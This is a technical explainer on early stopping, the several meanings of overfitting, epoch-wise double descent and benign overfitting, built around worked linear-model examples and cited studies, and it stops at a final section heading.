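# Early stopping, overfitting and the learning of abstractions in neural networks

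## What early stopping, overfitting and abstraction mean

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps meant to lower the loss, a measure of how far the network's answers are from the correct ones on a set of training examples. One pass through those examples is called an epoch. The goal is good answers on examples outside the training set, which a falling training loss does not guarantee.

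Early stopping is a common precaution in which whoever trains a network sets some examples aside, measures performance on them during training, and ends training (or goes back to an earlier copy of the network) when that performance stops improving. The usual reason is that further training mostly fits the network to accidental features of its training set. This assumes that the network would learn nothing useful later. That assumption came into question with the discovery of grokking, in which some networks begin to answer new cases correctly only long after they have fitted their training data. Whether early stopping keeps networks from learning general rules depends a good deal on what overfitting means and how one would recognise a general rule in a network.

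### The procedure

Practitioners usually split their data three ways. The training set drives the changes to the weights, the validation set decides when to stop, and nobody touches the test set until the end. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. At regular intervals, often after every epoch, compute a chosen measure on the validation set. Often this is the validation loss, the training objective measured on held-out data.
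2. If the result is the best so far, save a copy of the weights (a checkpoint) and set a counter to zero.
3. If it is not, add one to the counter.
4. Stop when the counter reaches a fixed number, called the patience, or when the training budget runs out.
5. Restore the saved checkpoint.

*Don't stop me now* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) defines the early stopping rule exactly. With patience T and a measure v for which higher is better, training ends at the first epoch t, later than T, at which the value of v from epoch t − T is at least as high as every value since, so a tie does not count as an improvement. The network from epoch t − T is kept, and the last T epochs serve only to check whether v would improve.

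How long early stopping waits for an improvement can affect which network it returns. *Keeping Deep Learning Models in Check* (2024) gives an example in which a patience of 20 epochs ends training at epoch 70 and returns the network from epoch 50. On the same curve, a patience of 40 epochs ends training at epoch 140 and returns the network from epoch 100, which has a lower validation loss.

Early stopping therefore combines two decisions, when to end the run and which checkpoint to keep. Apicella and colleagues measured their effects separately. They trained small networks on 26 tabular datasets for up to 20,000 epochs, recorded every epoch, and worked out afterwards which checkpoint a patience of 20 would have kept. The following results are for networks trained with the standard classification loss and judged by validation accuracy. When they used validation accuracy only to choose a checkpoint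 from the complete run, the worst 5% of runs fell at least 10.4% short of the best test accuracy reached at any point in the run. When they also used it to decide when to stop, the worst 5% fell at least 19.8% short. Some shortfall is unavoidable because the best test accuracy is identified in hindsight. A patience of 20 epochs is also short for a run of 20,000. But the difference between the two figures comes from ending training too soon.

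The validation score of the chosen checkpoint also makes the model look slightly better than it is, because it is the best of many scores. *path_boost* (2026), which describes a software package for gradient boosting, another step-by-step method, points out that the final result therefore has to come from a separate test set.

### Four things called overfitting

People use "overfitting" to mean at least four things, and arguments about whether it is bad often depend on which one the speaker means.

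In its mildest sense, overfitting is a gap between performance on the training data and on the validation data. Most networks that have trained for a while show this gap, because training directly improves performance on the training data and only indirectly improves it on the validation data. Validation performance can still be improving when there is a gap. *Machine Learning Students Overfit to Overfitting* (2022) lists as common student misconceptions the beliefs that training accuracy above validation accuracy proves overfitting and that a training loss of zero proves it.

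A rising validation loss means that, by this measure, the network was better some epochs ago. Early stopping usually uses this rise as the signal to end training.

Interpolation means fitting every training example exactly, including any that are wrongly labelled. Interpolation alone doesn't show how well a network will handle new cases. Label noise is randomness or error in the training targets that no rule can predict, such as a photograph of a cat labelled "dog". Without label noise, a network that has learned the right rule interpolates automatically. If a tenth of the labels are wrong at random, the network must also store information specific to those examples in order to interpolate.

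A network memorises when it produces training answers by storing individual examples rather than by using a rule that covers new ones. Suppose two networks train on half of all the sums of two two-digit numbers, and both interpolate, getting every training sum right. One uses a lookup table and the other adds. Their training accuracy is identical, so telling them apart requires testing them on the held-out sums or examining their internals. A network might also do both, adding in most cases and storing a few awkward ones.

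The adding network interpolates without memorising, and it may show hardly any gap between training and held-out performance. Another network might memorise a few mislabelled photographs while its validation loss keeps falling. An overfitting phase is a stretch of training in which the network fits the training data very well but its held-out performance is poor, flat or getting worse. This definition does not specify what happens inside the network.

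### How loss and accuracy can rise together

Even "held-out performance is getting worse" is ambiguous, because the two most common measures can move in opposite directions. Accuracy is the fraction of examples for which the network ranks the right answer first. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right answer, averaged over examples. It is close to zero when the network is confident and correct, and it grows without limit as the network becomes more confident in a wrong answer.

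Validation loss can rise while accuracy improves. For example, a network might be tested on ten validation examples with two possible answers each. Early in training, it gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 on eight examples and 0.4 on the other two. Accuracy is 80%, and the loss is 0.51 on each of the eight and 0.92 on each of the two, for a mean of 0.59. Later, it gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on nine examples and 0.001 on one. Accuracy is now 90%, but the mean loss has risen to 0.70. Of the total loss of 7.00, the nine correct answers contribute 0.09 and the single confident mistake contributes 6.91. Early stopping based on validation loss would keep the earlier network.

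Real networks do this. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, trained an image network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, for 4,000 epochs with no explicit safeguard against overfitting:

| After epoch | Validation loss | Wrong on validation images | Wrong on training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.52 | 12.4% | 4% |
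| 100 | 0.55 | 10.4% | 1.2% |
| 200 | 0.77 | 11.1% | 0.6% |
| 400 | 0.77 | 9.1% | 0.07% |
| 2,000 | 1.01 | 8.92% | 0% |
| 4,000 | 1.18 | 8.9% | 0% |

Of these six checkpoints, the one with the lowest validation loss makes the most mistakes. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) saw the same pattern on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Test error fell from 29% to 27% while the test loss was rising.

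Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can lower the training loss further just by scaling up the weights in its last layer, which makes every probability more extreme without changing any decision. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) describes a network that had reached 100% training accuracy by epoch 300 and, over the next 50 epochs, continued to move training examples into the highest band of confidence. The extra confidence lowers the loss on validation examples the network classifies correctly but raises it on those it misclassifies. *Overfitting Mechanism and Avoidance in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) separated the two groups and found that the misclassified examples accounted for the whole rise in validation loss, while accuracy stayed almost constant.

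Soudry and colleagues proved a version of this for linear classifiers on data that a flat boundary can separate. After t steps of gradient descent, the weights behave like ŵ · log t plus a remainder that grows much more slowly, where ŵ is the direction whose boundary leaves the widest margin around the training examples. The boundary can keep improving, very slowly, long after the training error has reached zero. The weights also keep growing, so if the widest-margin boundary misclassifies even one validation example, the loss on that example grows in proportion to the size of the weights, and the validation loss rises at least as fast as log t. The theorem extends to deep networks only in restricted cases, so the CIFAR-10 run illustrates it but does not follow from it.

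Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, split the loss into two parts. Refinement error is the loss that remains after the best possible readjustment of the network's probabilities, and it reflects how well the network tells the classes apart. Calibration error is the loss that this readjustment removes, and it reflects over- or underconfidence. They found that the two reach their minimums at different times in training, so the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss is best for neither. In the ten examples above, rescaling the network's confidence by a single factor, chosen to suit those examples, lowers the early loss from 0.59 to 0.50 and the later loss from 0.70 to 0.41. The later network was already better at telling right from wrong answers, but its loss was higher before rescaling because it was badly overconfident.

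A rising validation loss can still be a good reason to stop training. In *Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset* (2026), validation loss was lowest around epochs 4 to 6 and then rose, and validation accuracy fell from 74.77% to 73.60% between epochs 6 and 9. Both measures therefore favored stopping, but three epochs is a short period from which to judge whether accuracy would have recovered. In Soudry and colleagues' run, validation error also rose by 0.7 points between epochs 100 and 200, then fell well below its earlier level.

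Growing weights drive much of this, and weight decay limits their growth by pulling them steadily towards zero during training. Each training step multiplies every weight by a number slightly below one and then applies the ordinary update. For plain gradient descent, this is equivalent to adding a penalty on large weights to the loss. Guo and colleagues found that networks with less weight decay had worse calibration, and that increasing weight decay kept improving calibration well past the amount that was best for accuracy. Once a network has fitted its data, the training loss has little effect on the weights, but weight decay still pulls them towards zero and can keep them changing on its own.

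### Making abstraction measurable

Abstraction is the vaguest of these terms. A workable definition is a learned rule or internal representation that gives correct answers on cases unlike those in the training set. Researchers have three main ways to check whether a network has learned an abstraction.

The most direct test of abstraction is accuracy on out-of-distribution data, meaning test cases that differ from the training data in some systematic way. For a network trained on sums of two-digit numbers, these could be sums of four-digit numbers. An ordinary validation set is in-distribution because it is drawn at random from the same data as the training set. High out-of-distribution accuracy is good evidence that the network learned something general, though a shortcut may also work on the new cases. A network that has learned a sound rule may also fail for other reasons, such as never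 having seen an input of that length.

Another way is to find a circuit, a part of the network that carries out an identifiable computation. Researchers work out what particular units compute and then interfere with them. If they switch off the part that supposedly does the adding, the network should stop answering new sums correctly. This gives evidence about the mechanism itself, but it is laborious, and someone has to guess what computation to look for.

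One can also look for a structured representation, in which the network's internal activity mirrors the structure of the task. If a network that handles dates represents the seven days of the week in order around a ring, it has learned something about weeks. This is weaker evidence than a circuit, because the network may have this representation without using it to produce its answers.

The choice among these definitions affects what early stopping can be said to miss. Suppose a network replaces a shortcut with a proper rule, and the two agree on nearly every validation example. Validation accuracy will stay flat, and a stopping rule based on it may well end training before the change is complete. A flat curve on in-distribution data is therefore weak evidence that a network has finished learning.

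### Three questions

It helps to separate three questions. One is whether early stopping misses abstractions that the network would learn later. A single long run can answer this if we compare the checkpoint that the stopping rule keeps with later ones, using one of the measures of abstraction.

Whether the overfitting phase is harmless is a separate question, which requires comparing a network that went through the phase with one that avoided it. The comparison should cover everything the user cares about, including accuracy on new cases, the quality of the predicted probabilities and the effect of any mislabelled examples.

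To test whether the overfitting phase is necessary for the general solution to form, researchers have to remove the phase, perhaps with more data or stronger weight decay, and see whether the general solution still appears. Observing a single run isn't enough, because it shows only that the overfitting came first.

Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the others. In the CIFAR-10 run above, stopping early would have missed an improvement, since later checkpoints make fewer mistakes. But the same stretch of training more than doubled the validation loss, which harms anyone who relies on the probabilities. A phase of overfitting can also be harmless but useless, if the network is no better after it than before. And where a late checkpoint has learned a rule that the early one lacked, a different training set-up might have learned that rule without overfitting.

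Even if a general solution required an overfitting phase, a sufficiently patient stopping rule could wait until the phase ended and keep the better network. The phase might also leave the network with stored noise or inflated confidence.

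## How stopping time selects what a network learns

Linear regression is the simplest setting in which one can calculate exactly what early stopping leaves out. The model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, and training adjusts the weights to minimize the squared differences between the model's outputs and the targets (least squares). Gradient descent does this by repeatedly moving the weights a small step in the direction that reduces this error fastest. It fits some patterns in the data much sooner than others, so the stopping time determines which patterns end up in the model.

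### What gradient descent has fitted after t steps

The inputs in a dataset vary more along some directions than along others. In photographs, for example, overall brightness varies much more than the difference between two neighbouring pixels. One can choose these directions to be uncorrelated, and gradient descent then acts on each separately. The eigenvalue λ of a direction is the average squared size of the inputs along it.

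Let w be the model's weight along one direction and w* the value that fits the training data best. The part of the loss that depends on w is ½λ(w − w*)², and its slope is λ(w − w*). A step of size η changes w by ηλ(w* − w), so it closes a fraction ηλ of the remaining gap. If w starts at zero and ηλ is below 1, then after t steps

w = [1 − (1 − ηλ)^t] · w*

The term in brackets is the fitted fraction. With η = 0.1, it reaches one half after about 7 steps when λ is 1, 69 steps when λ is 0.1, and 693 when λ is 0.01.

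The best-fitting value w* is itself the sum of the true value and an error that comes from noise in the training targets. Gradient descent moves towards the sum and has no means of telling the two apart. If the fitted fraction is f, the model still lacks a fraction 1 − f of the signal and has taken on a fraction f of the noise. On average, the direction then adds

(1 − f)² · S + f² · N

to the excess test error, meaning the error beyond what the true rule would make. Here S is the cost of ignoring the signal altogether and N is the cost of fitting the noise completely. The signal term falls during training and the noise term rises, so each direction has its own best stopping time. Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, proved that adding up these terms closely approximates the test error when there are many more training examples than directions. In their model, N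 is the variance of the noise divided by the number of training examples, so more data weakens the case for stopping early.

### The resemblance to ridge regression

Ridge regression, the linear counterpart of weight decay, is least squares with a penalty on large weights. With a penalty of strength α, the fitted fraction at the end of training is λ/(λ + α). Like early stopping, this leaves directions with large λ nearly intact and shrinks those with small λ towards zero. The two methods roughly match when α = 1/(ηt), so each further step of training is like weakening the penalty slightly. After 30 steps of gradient descent with η = 0.1, the fitted fractions for directions with λ equal to 1, 0.1 and 0.01 are 96%, 26% and 3.0%. With the matching ridge penalty, they are 75%, 23% and 2.9%.

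Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, proved bounds on how much early stopping and ridge regression differ when the steps are very small. At the matching penalty, the expected squared error of the early-stopped weights is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression, for any inputs. Averaged over true signals with no preferred direction, the error at the best stopping time is between 1 and 1.22 times the ridge error at the best penalty.

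In both methods, how much of a direction is kept depends on its eigenvalue λ. Because λ depends only on the inputs, it does not show whether the direction helps to predict the target, so neither method is guaranteed to suit a particular problem. Early stopping works well when most of the signal lies in directions along which the inputs vary a lot, because it then leaves out mainly noise. When a small variation in the inputs matters to the answer, early stopping removes that signal along with any noise that gradient descent learns equally slowly.

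In the extreme case, λ = 0 and the training inputs don't vary along the direction at all. A model with more weights than training examples has many such directions. The fitted fraction stays at zero however long training lasts, so the model learns neither signal nor noise there. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, identified this "frozen subspace" as one reason why very large networks can overfit less than expected even without early stopping. Gradient descent also never changes the initial weights along these directions, which fits their finding that low error requires small initial weights.

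### A worked example

Suppose the data have three directions and η = 0.1. A strong signal has λ = 1 and adds 1 to the test error if the model does not fit it. A direction with λ = 0.1 contains only noise, which adds 0.3 if the model fits it completely. A weak signal has λ = 0.01 and adds 0.5 if the model does not fit it. In a real dataset most directions would contain both signal and noise, but separating them makes the arithmetic easier.

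| Step | Strong signal not yet fitted | Noise fitted | Weak signal not yet fitted | Excess test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 30 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 200 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| 3,000 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |

By step 30 the model has learned the strong signal and almost nothing else. Over the next 170 steps it fits noise faster than it learns the weak signal, and the error rises. After that, little noise is left to fit, but the model keeps learning the weak signal, and the error falls well below its earlier minimum.

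When the error is checked after every step, it reaches a low at step 32 and does not fall below that value until step 462. An early stopping rule with a patience shorter than 430 steps therefore returns the model from step 32, which has learned about 3% of the weak signal. If the weak signal did not exist, stopping there would be a good decision, because the error would be 0.02 at step 30 and would then rise to 0.30 and stay there. The validation curves for the two cases look similar until about step 200, since in both the error drops quickly and then starts to rise.

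The model learns the weak signal late only because that signal's direction has a small λ. If we use a step size 100 times larger in that direction alone, the model learns the weak signal as fast as the strong one. The error at step 30 is then about 0.02, far below the 0.30 that the original run reached after 3,000 steps. The error still rises afterwards as the model fits the noise, but by then the model has no signal left to learn, so early stopping is the right policy. So in the original run, the overfitting phase came before the better solution but did not help produce it.

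The remedy depends on knowing where the signal is. If we also speed up the noise direction to the same rate, the error at step 30 is 0.28, and no stopping time brings it below 0.25. Early stopping can only separate signal from noise when the model learns them at different speeds. For their linear model, Heckel and Yilmaz derived the ideal step sizes, which make every direction reach its best point at the same step, but the formula requires the size of the true signal in each direction. In practice one would have to try several settings and compare them on validation data.

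### Epoch-wise double descent in deep networks

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found curves of this shape in deep networks. They called the pattern epoch-wise double descent because test error falls, rises and falls again as the number of epochs grows. Their image networks were ResNet18s, a standard 18-layer design, and simpler five-layer convolutional networks, which apply small filters across an image. For 20% label noise, they gave each training image a 20% chance of a random wrong label, drawn once before training. They trained the ResNets for 4,000 epochs without weight decay and mostly measured test error against correct labels.

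On CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise, the way test error changed during training depended on the size of the ResNet. In small networks, which never came close to fitting the training set, test error kept falling. In medium-sized networks, which could only just fit it, test error fell and then rose, so stopping early was best. In large networks, test error fell, rose and fell again (double descent), with the peak near the point where training error approached zero. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) reports a similar division for convolutional networks with the same amount of noise. Networks above a certain width showed a second descent, but in narrower ones test error did not come back down within 4,000 epochs.

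Label noise strongly affected whether Nakkiran and colleagues saw epoch-wise double descent. The table shows where they saw it; a dash means they did not report a test.

| Network and task | No added noise | 10% noise | 20% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | No | Yes | Yes |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Five-layer network, CIFAR-10 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Five-layer network, CIFAR-100 | No | – | – |
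| Transformer, translation | No | – | – |

Nakkiran and colleagues regard added label noise as a stand-in for anything that makes a task hard for a network to represent, and they don't think double descent is fundamentally about wrong labels. They may be right, but they found epoch-wise double descent only in experiments where they had corrupted the labels.

Test error can fall a second time and still end above its first minimum, so a second descent does not by itself mean that early stopping gives a worse result. However, Nakkiran and colleagues found cases with 10% label noise in which test error ended below the first minimum. Early stopping with a short patience would have missed that improvement.

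"Deep Double Descent" explains the effect of training time through effective model complexity, the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit with almost no error. This number grows with training time. When it is close to the size of the training set, the network can only just fit the data, and fitting the wrong labels distorts the whole function. With more training, the network can fit the data in many ways and can find one that fits the wrong labels with less damage elsewhere. On this view, early stopping helps only in the fairly narrow range where a network can barely fit its training set.

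### Removing the second descent

Heckel and Yilmaz instead proposed that epoch-wise double descent comes from unequal learning speeds, as in the worked example. They gave two reasons to doubt that complexity is the cause. First, linear models can show the effect even with far fewer weights than training examples, so it does not require a model large enough to fit all the training data. Second, they measured how much a convolutional network's predictions change when it is retrained on different data. This variance only rose during training, whereas in the usual explanation of why test error peaks at a certain model size, it rises and then falls as the model grows.

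Their more persuasive evidence comes from changing how fast different layers learn. In a five-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise, they examined how strongly each layer's weights influence the predictions at the start of training. The final layer had most of the influence, which suggested that it learns faster than the convolutional layers that extract image features. When they gave the final layer a smaller step size, the double descent disappeared and the lowest test error during training improved. Using smaller steps in the later half of a ResNet-18's layers also eliminated the double descent.

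In the five-layer network, an early-stopped run could reach a better solution than before without first going through a phase of rising error. This is evidence that the overfitting phase is not necessary, at least for this kind of improvement. The explanation may be incomplete, however, because changing a layer's step size alters many things about training at once, and Heckel and Yilmaz offer no theory for these two networks, only an analogy with simpler ones.

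Pezeshki, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics*, removed the second descent in a different way. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with 15% label noise for 1,000 epochs, varied the amount of weight decay, and averaged the results over 50 random starts. With little weight decay, test error showed a double descent. With an intermediate amount, it fell and then rose without falling again. Their linear model behaves similarly because weight decay and early stopping enter its equations as a sum, α + 1/(ηt). When the weight decay term α is large, more training barely reduces this sum, so the model never learns the slow features.

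Slowing the final layer and adding weight decay both flatten the second descent, but they affect what the network learns differently. Slowing the final layer, as Heckel and Yilmaz do, lets the network learn the slow part of the signal in time for early stopping to keep it. According to Pezeshki and colleagues, intermediate weight decay stops the network from learning that part at all. A smooth validation curve with a single minimum can therefore mean either that the network has learned everything useful by that point or that the training set-up has kept it from learning some of it.

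In the linear model of Pezeshki and colleagues, whether a network appears to overfit can also depend on the length of the run. When they made one group of features extremely slow to learn, test error rose to a high plateau, as in ordinary overfitting. When the difference in speed was smaller, test error climbed towards the same plateau and then fell. The early part of the curves is not enough to tell the two cases apart.

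### Newer tests

In *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) trained three fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with 30% label noise and tracked correctly and wrongly labelled images separately. The largest network, with seven layers, learned only the correctly labelled images for the first 100 epochs. From epoch 100 to about 7,000 it also learned the wrong labels, and its test loss rose. Its test loss then fell until epoch 100,000, although the network still fitted the wrong labels well.

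Unequal learning speeds could explain the order of learning, but Kubo and colleagues argue that speed alone cannot explain why a network generalises well while fitting so many wrong labels. In the worked example, the penalty for fitted noise stays at 0.30 however long training continues. They found that the network's internal activity for wrongly labelled images moved away from that for correctly labelled images of the same class, and suggest that the network confines the noise to separate pathways. They also saw one unit become unusually active from around the time the test loss began to fall. They propose that this unit helps compress the general patterns into a small part of the network, leaving the rest free to store exceptions.

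This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it so far is only correlational. The five-layer network separated the two kinds of image about as well as the seven-layer one and eventually developed highly active units too, yet it showed no double descent in a million epochs. So neither the separation nor the highly active units can be enough on their own to produce double descent.

Class imbalance may also cause a network to learn features at different speeds. *Double Descent and Overparameterization in Particle Physics Data* (2025) describes networks that sort simulated particle collisions into four types. Large networks showed epoch-wise double descent on 7 million events in which the types occurred at their natural, unequal rates, but not on 800,000 events with equal numbers of each type. The paper hypothesizes that imbalance affects how quickly a network learns individual features.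 This is consistent with the linear model, since rare events contribute little to the average gradient. But the datasets also differ almost ninefold in size, so the comparison doesn't isolate imbalance as the cause.

*Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) extends the question to diffusion models, which learn to generate data by removing noise from corrupted examples. The smallest networks improved throughout training, while medium-sized ones eventually overfitted. In the largest, test loss reached a minimum after about 10,000 updates, then rose and fell again. The paper treats this as distinct from epoch-wise double descent in supervised learning, where networks learn from labelled examples, so the cause may not be the same.

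*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) questions how much this matters in practice, because double descent should not be expected under common training methods that include early stopping. This is partly true by construction, since a run that ends at the first minimum cannot show a second descent. We therefore cannot infer from the absence of a second descent in such runs whether longer training would have helped.

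### How far the linear account carries

In linear regression, the data determine the directions and their eigenvalues before training begins. A neural network has a counterpart to these directions, which depends on how a small change in each weight would alter the predictions. If the network is extremely wide, its weights need to change very little, so their effect on the predictions stays nearly constant and the formula for the fitted fraction holds approximately. Heckel and Yilmaz rely on this to prove an upper bound on the test error of networks with two layers of weights. Their theorem requires a width that grows with the tenth power of the number of training examples, far beyond any practical network, though they note that this exponent could be improved.

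Practical networks change their features as they learn. A network may learn a pattern slowly at first, then quickly once an earlier layer has learned to pick it out, so learning speeds at the start of training may be poor predictors of later learning. The formula can fail even in a purely linear network. *Towards Understanding Epoch-wise Double Descent in Two-layer Linear Neural Networks* (2024) studies networks with two linear layers, which can compute only what a single linear layer could. It finds another possible contributor to double descent that single-layer models lack.

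*A Dynamic View of the Double Descent* (Borkar, 2025) also relies on different time scales. It derives the pattern from a fast and a slow process within gradient descent, and presents this as a plausible explanation. *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025) instead interprets the second descent as a compression phase, in which the network discards irrelevant details after fitting the data. The layer-speed experiments favour unequal speeds as the explanation for the image networks that Heckel and Yilmaz tested, but they don't rule out compression in other networks.

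The linear model has a more basic limit for studying abstraction, because it never builds a new representation or replaces stored answers with a rule. Its weak signal is present in the inputs from the start, and gradient descent only has to increase one weight. The model shows that a stopping rule can prevent useful learning, and that the overfitting that precedes this learning may be avoidable. It cannot show whether a network that has memorised its training data will go on to find a general algorithm.

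## When fitting noisy data harms, does no harm, or is required

In the three-direction example above, fitting the noise completely added 0.30 to the test error, and the increase remained however long training continued. In other problems, fitting noisy data exactly adds almost nothing to the test error, and in some, fitting the data closely reduces it. Theorems exist for all three outcomes, but they make different assumptions about the loss, the amount of noise and the shape of the data, which explains most of the apparent conflict between them.

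### Harm: logistic regression with noisy labels

Logistic regression sorts examples into two classes by giving the first class a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the output of a linear model. In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) study problems in which this model is correct, meaning that each label is drawn at random with the probability given by some true weights w*. The inputs are Gaussian, and the true probabilities are moderate enough that even a classifier that uses w* misclassifies a constant share of examples.

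The problems are also overparameterised, which here means that the inputs vary along at least as many directions as there are training examples, n. Whatever the training labels are, some set of weights fits them exactly, although no weights could classify every new case correctly. Gradient descent eventually finds an exact fit, and the weights then grow without limit, as in Soudry and colleagues' theorem.

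Wu and colleagues prove that the logistic loss on new examples then tends to infinity. The predicted probabilities approach 0 or 1 while the true probabilities lie in between, so the average squared gap between the two stays above a positive constant however large the training set is.

Stopping at the right step avoids both problems. As n grows, the stopped model's loss approaches the lowest possible value, which makes the model consistent (its error rate approaches the best achievable) and calibrated (its probabilities approach the true ones). In the proof, the target is either w* or a simplified version that keeps only its most important directions, and gradient descent stops when the training loss first falls to the target's. One step earlier, the weights are no further from the target than the target is from zero. The stopped model therefore fits the training data as well as the target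 does and still has fairly small weights, which limits how much noise it can absorb.

This stopping time depends on the training loss of w*, which nobody knows in practice. Wu and colleagues present the theorem as a guarantee for an optimally tuned stopping time, not as a usable algorithm. The natural substitute is to choose the stopping time with a validation set, but the theorem does not cover how well that would work.

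An infinite loss could still be harmless if only the predicted class matters, as in the CIFAR-10 run where accuracy improved while the validation loss doubled. Wu and colleagues therefore also bound the error rate, which does not depend on the size of the weights. They consider problems with n training examples and about n · ln n directions, only a few of which affect the label. With high probability, the error rate of every classifier that interpolates the training set then exceeds the best possible rate by at least a constant times 1/√(ln n). Halving this bound requires raising n to its fourth power, for instance from a thousand examples to a trillion. To bring the excess error down to ε, an interpolating classifier needs a number of examples exponential in 1/ε², while early-stopped gradient descent needs only a polynomial number.

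In a simulation with 1,000 examples and 2,000 directions, excess loss and excess error were both small at a suitable stopping time and rose as gradient descent began to interpolate. The same upper bounds hold, with small changes, for logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, so the benefit is not unique to early stopping.

### No harm: many weak directions

In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) ask when a linear model with squared loss can fit noisy targets exactly and still predict almost as well as the true rule. With more weights than examples, many sets of weights fit exactly. The paper studies the set with the smallest norm, which gradient descent reaches if it starts from zero.

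Suppose one strong direction has eigenvalue 1 and carries the whole signal, while 100,000 weak directions have eigenvalue 0.0001 each. There are 1,000 training examples, whose targets have noise of variance σ². In so many dimensions, the components of any two examples along the weak directions are almost at right angles, so each example has a nearly private direction. The model can fit the noise in one target by placing weight along that example's private direction, with hardly any effect on its other predictions. A new input overlaps slightly with each of the 1,000 private directions, but the overlaps have random signs and mostly cancel. The fitted noise therefore adds about σ² · 1,000/100,000 to the test error, or 1% of the noise variance. With only 2,000 weak directions, the private directions overlap much more, and the fitted noise adds about σ².

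The weak directions must also be weak in total. Together they act on the strong direction like a ridge penalty equal to the sum of their eigenvalues divided by n. Here the penalty is 10/1,000 = 0.01, so the model fits 1/(1 + 0.01), or 99%, of the signal. If each weak eigenvalue were 0.01 instead, the penalty would be 1 and the model would fit only half of the signal.

For the general theorem, put the eigenvalues in descending order and consider the directions that remain after the first k. Two effective ranks measure how many of them there are, in a sense that discounts small ones:

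r_k = (sum of the remaining eigenvalues) / (the largest remaining eigenvalue)

R_k = (sum of the remaining eigenvalues)² / (sum of their squares)

If the remaining eigenvalues are all equal, both ranks are simply the number of remaining directions. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a certain constant times n. This marks the border between strong and weak directions. Up to constant factors, Bartlett and colleagues show, the expected cost of the noise is

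σ² · (k*/n + n/R_k*)

The first term is the usual error from estimating k* weights from n noisy examples. The second is the error from noise spread over the weak directions. Overfitting is benign, meaning that the error it adds goes to zero as n grows, when k*/n, n/R_k* and r_0/n all go to zero. The last condition preserves the signal. In the example, k* is 1, R_1 is 100,000 and r_0 is 11.

These conditions are hard to satisfy together, because the weak eigenvalues must be numerous and similar in size but have a small sum. If the eigenvalues form a fixed infinite sequence whose kth term shrinks like a power of k, possibly with a logarithmic factor, overfitting is benign only when that term shrinks like 1/(k · (ln k)^β) with β above 1, which is barely fast enough for the sum to be finite. Overfitting can be benign for a much wider range of eigenvalues when the number of directions grows faster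 than n. The main eigenvalues can then shrink very quickly, provided that every direction also has the same small amount of extra variance.

The theorem applies only to the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) finds that for other norms, whether overfitting is benign can depend on whether the inputs are Gaussian.

High dimension can make interpolation nearly harmless for non-linear methods too. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018), in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, analyse a method that divides the input space into simplices (triangles, in two dimensions) with training examples at the corners and interpolates linearly inside each one. If one corner has a wrong label and the rest are right, the method predicts the wrong class in about 1/2^d of the simplex, where d is the dimension. Copying the label of the nearest training example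 would give the wrong answer in about 1/d of it. For d = 10, these fractions are about 0.1% and 10%. However, every mislabelled example leaves a small pocket of wrong answers around it, and with enough data such pockets lie close to almost any input. The pockets would hardly raise average test error, but Belkin and colleagues suggest them as an explanation for adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a model fail.

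### Between harmless and catastrophic

Many methods fall between these extremes. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) classifies learning methods by what happens to their test error as the number of noisy training examples grows without limit. A benign method approaches the lowest possible error. A catastrophic method does no better than guessing in classification, and its error grows without bound in regression. A tempered method approaches an error between the two.

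They work out all three cases for kernel regression, which is linear regression on a very large set of features computed from the inputs. If the kernel's eigenvalues shrink like 1/i^α with α above 1, the test error of an exact fit approaches α · σ², which is (α − 1) · σ² more than the noise alone would cause. For the Laplace kernel, a common choice, α is 1 + 1/d in d dimensions, so the excess is σ²/d. The Gaussian kernel's eigenvalues shrink faster than any power of 1/i, and an exact fit is catastrophic. The derivation uses approximations from statistical physics that are not fully rigorous, but simulations match it closely.

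Mallinar and colleagues found tempered overfitting in image networks. They trained wide ResNets to interpolation on CIFAR-10, reduced to two classes (animals and vehicles), with some labels flipped. As the training set grew, the test error levelled off above zero, at a value that rose with the share of flipped labels. On photographs of the house numbers 0 and 1, networks stopped at the best moment approached zero error as the dataset grew, even with a good deal of label noise, but fully trained networks did not.

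Mallinar and colleagues also followed a single network trained to learn a constant function from noisy targets. Its test error was close to optimal early on, then rose as it fitted the noise, with no second descent. The function had no further structure for longer training to find. The datasets were at most moderate in size, and they leave open whether interpolating networks are benign on other tasks.

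### A network that overfits badly and then harmlessly

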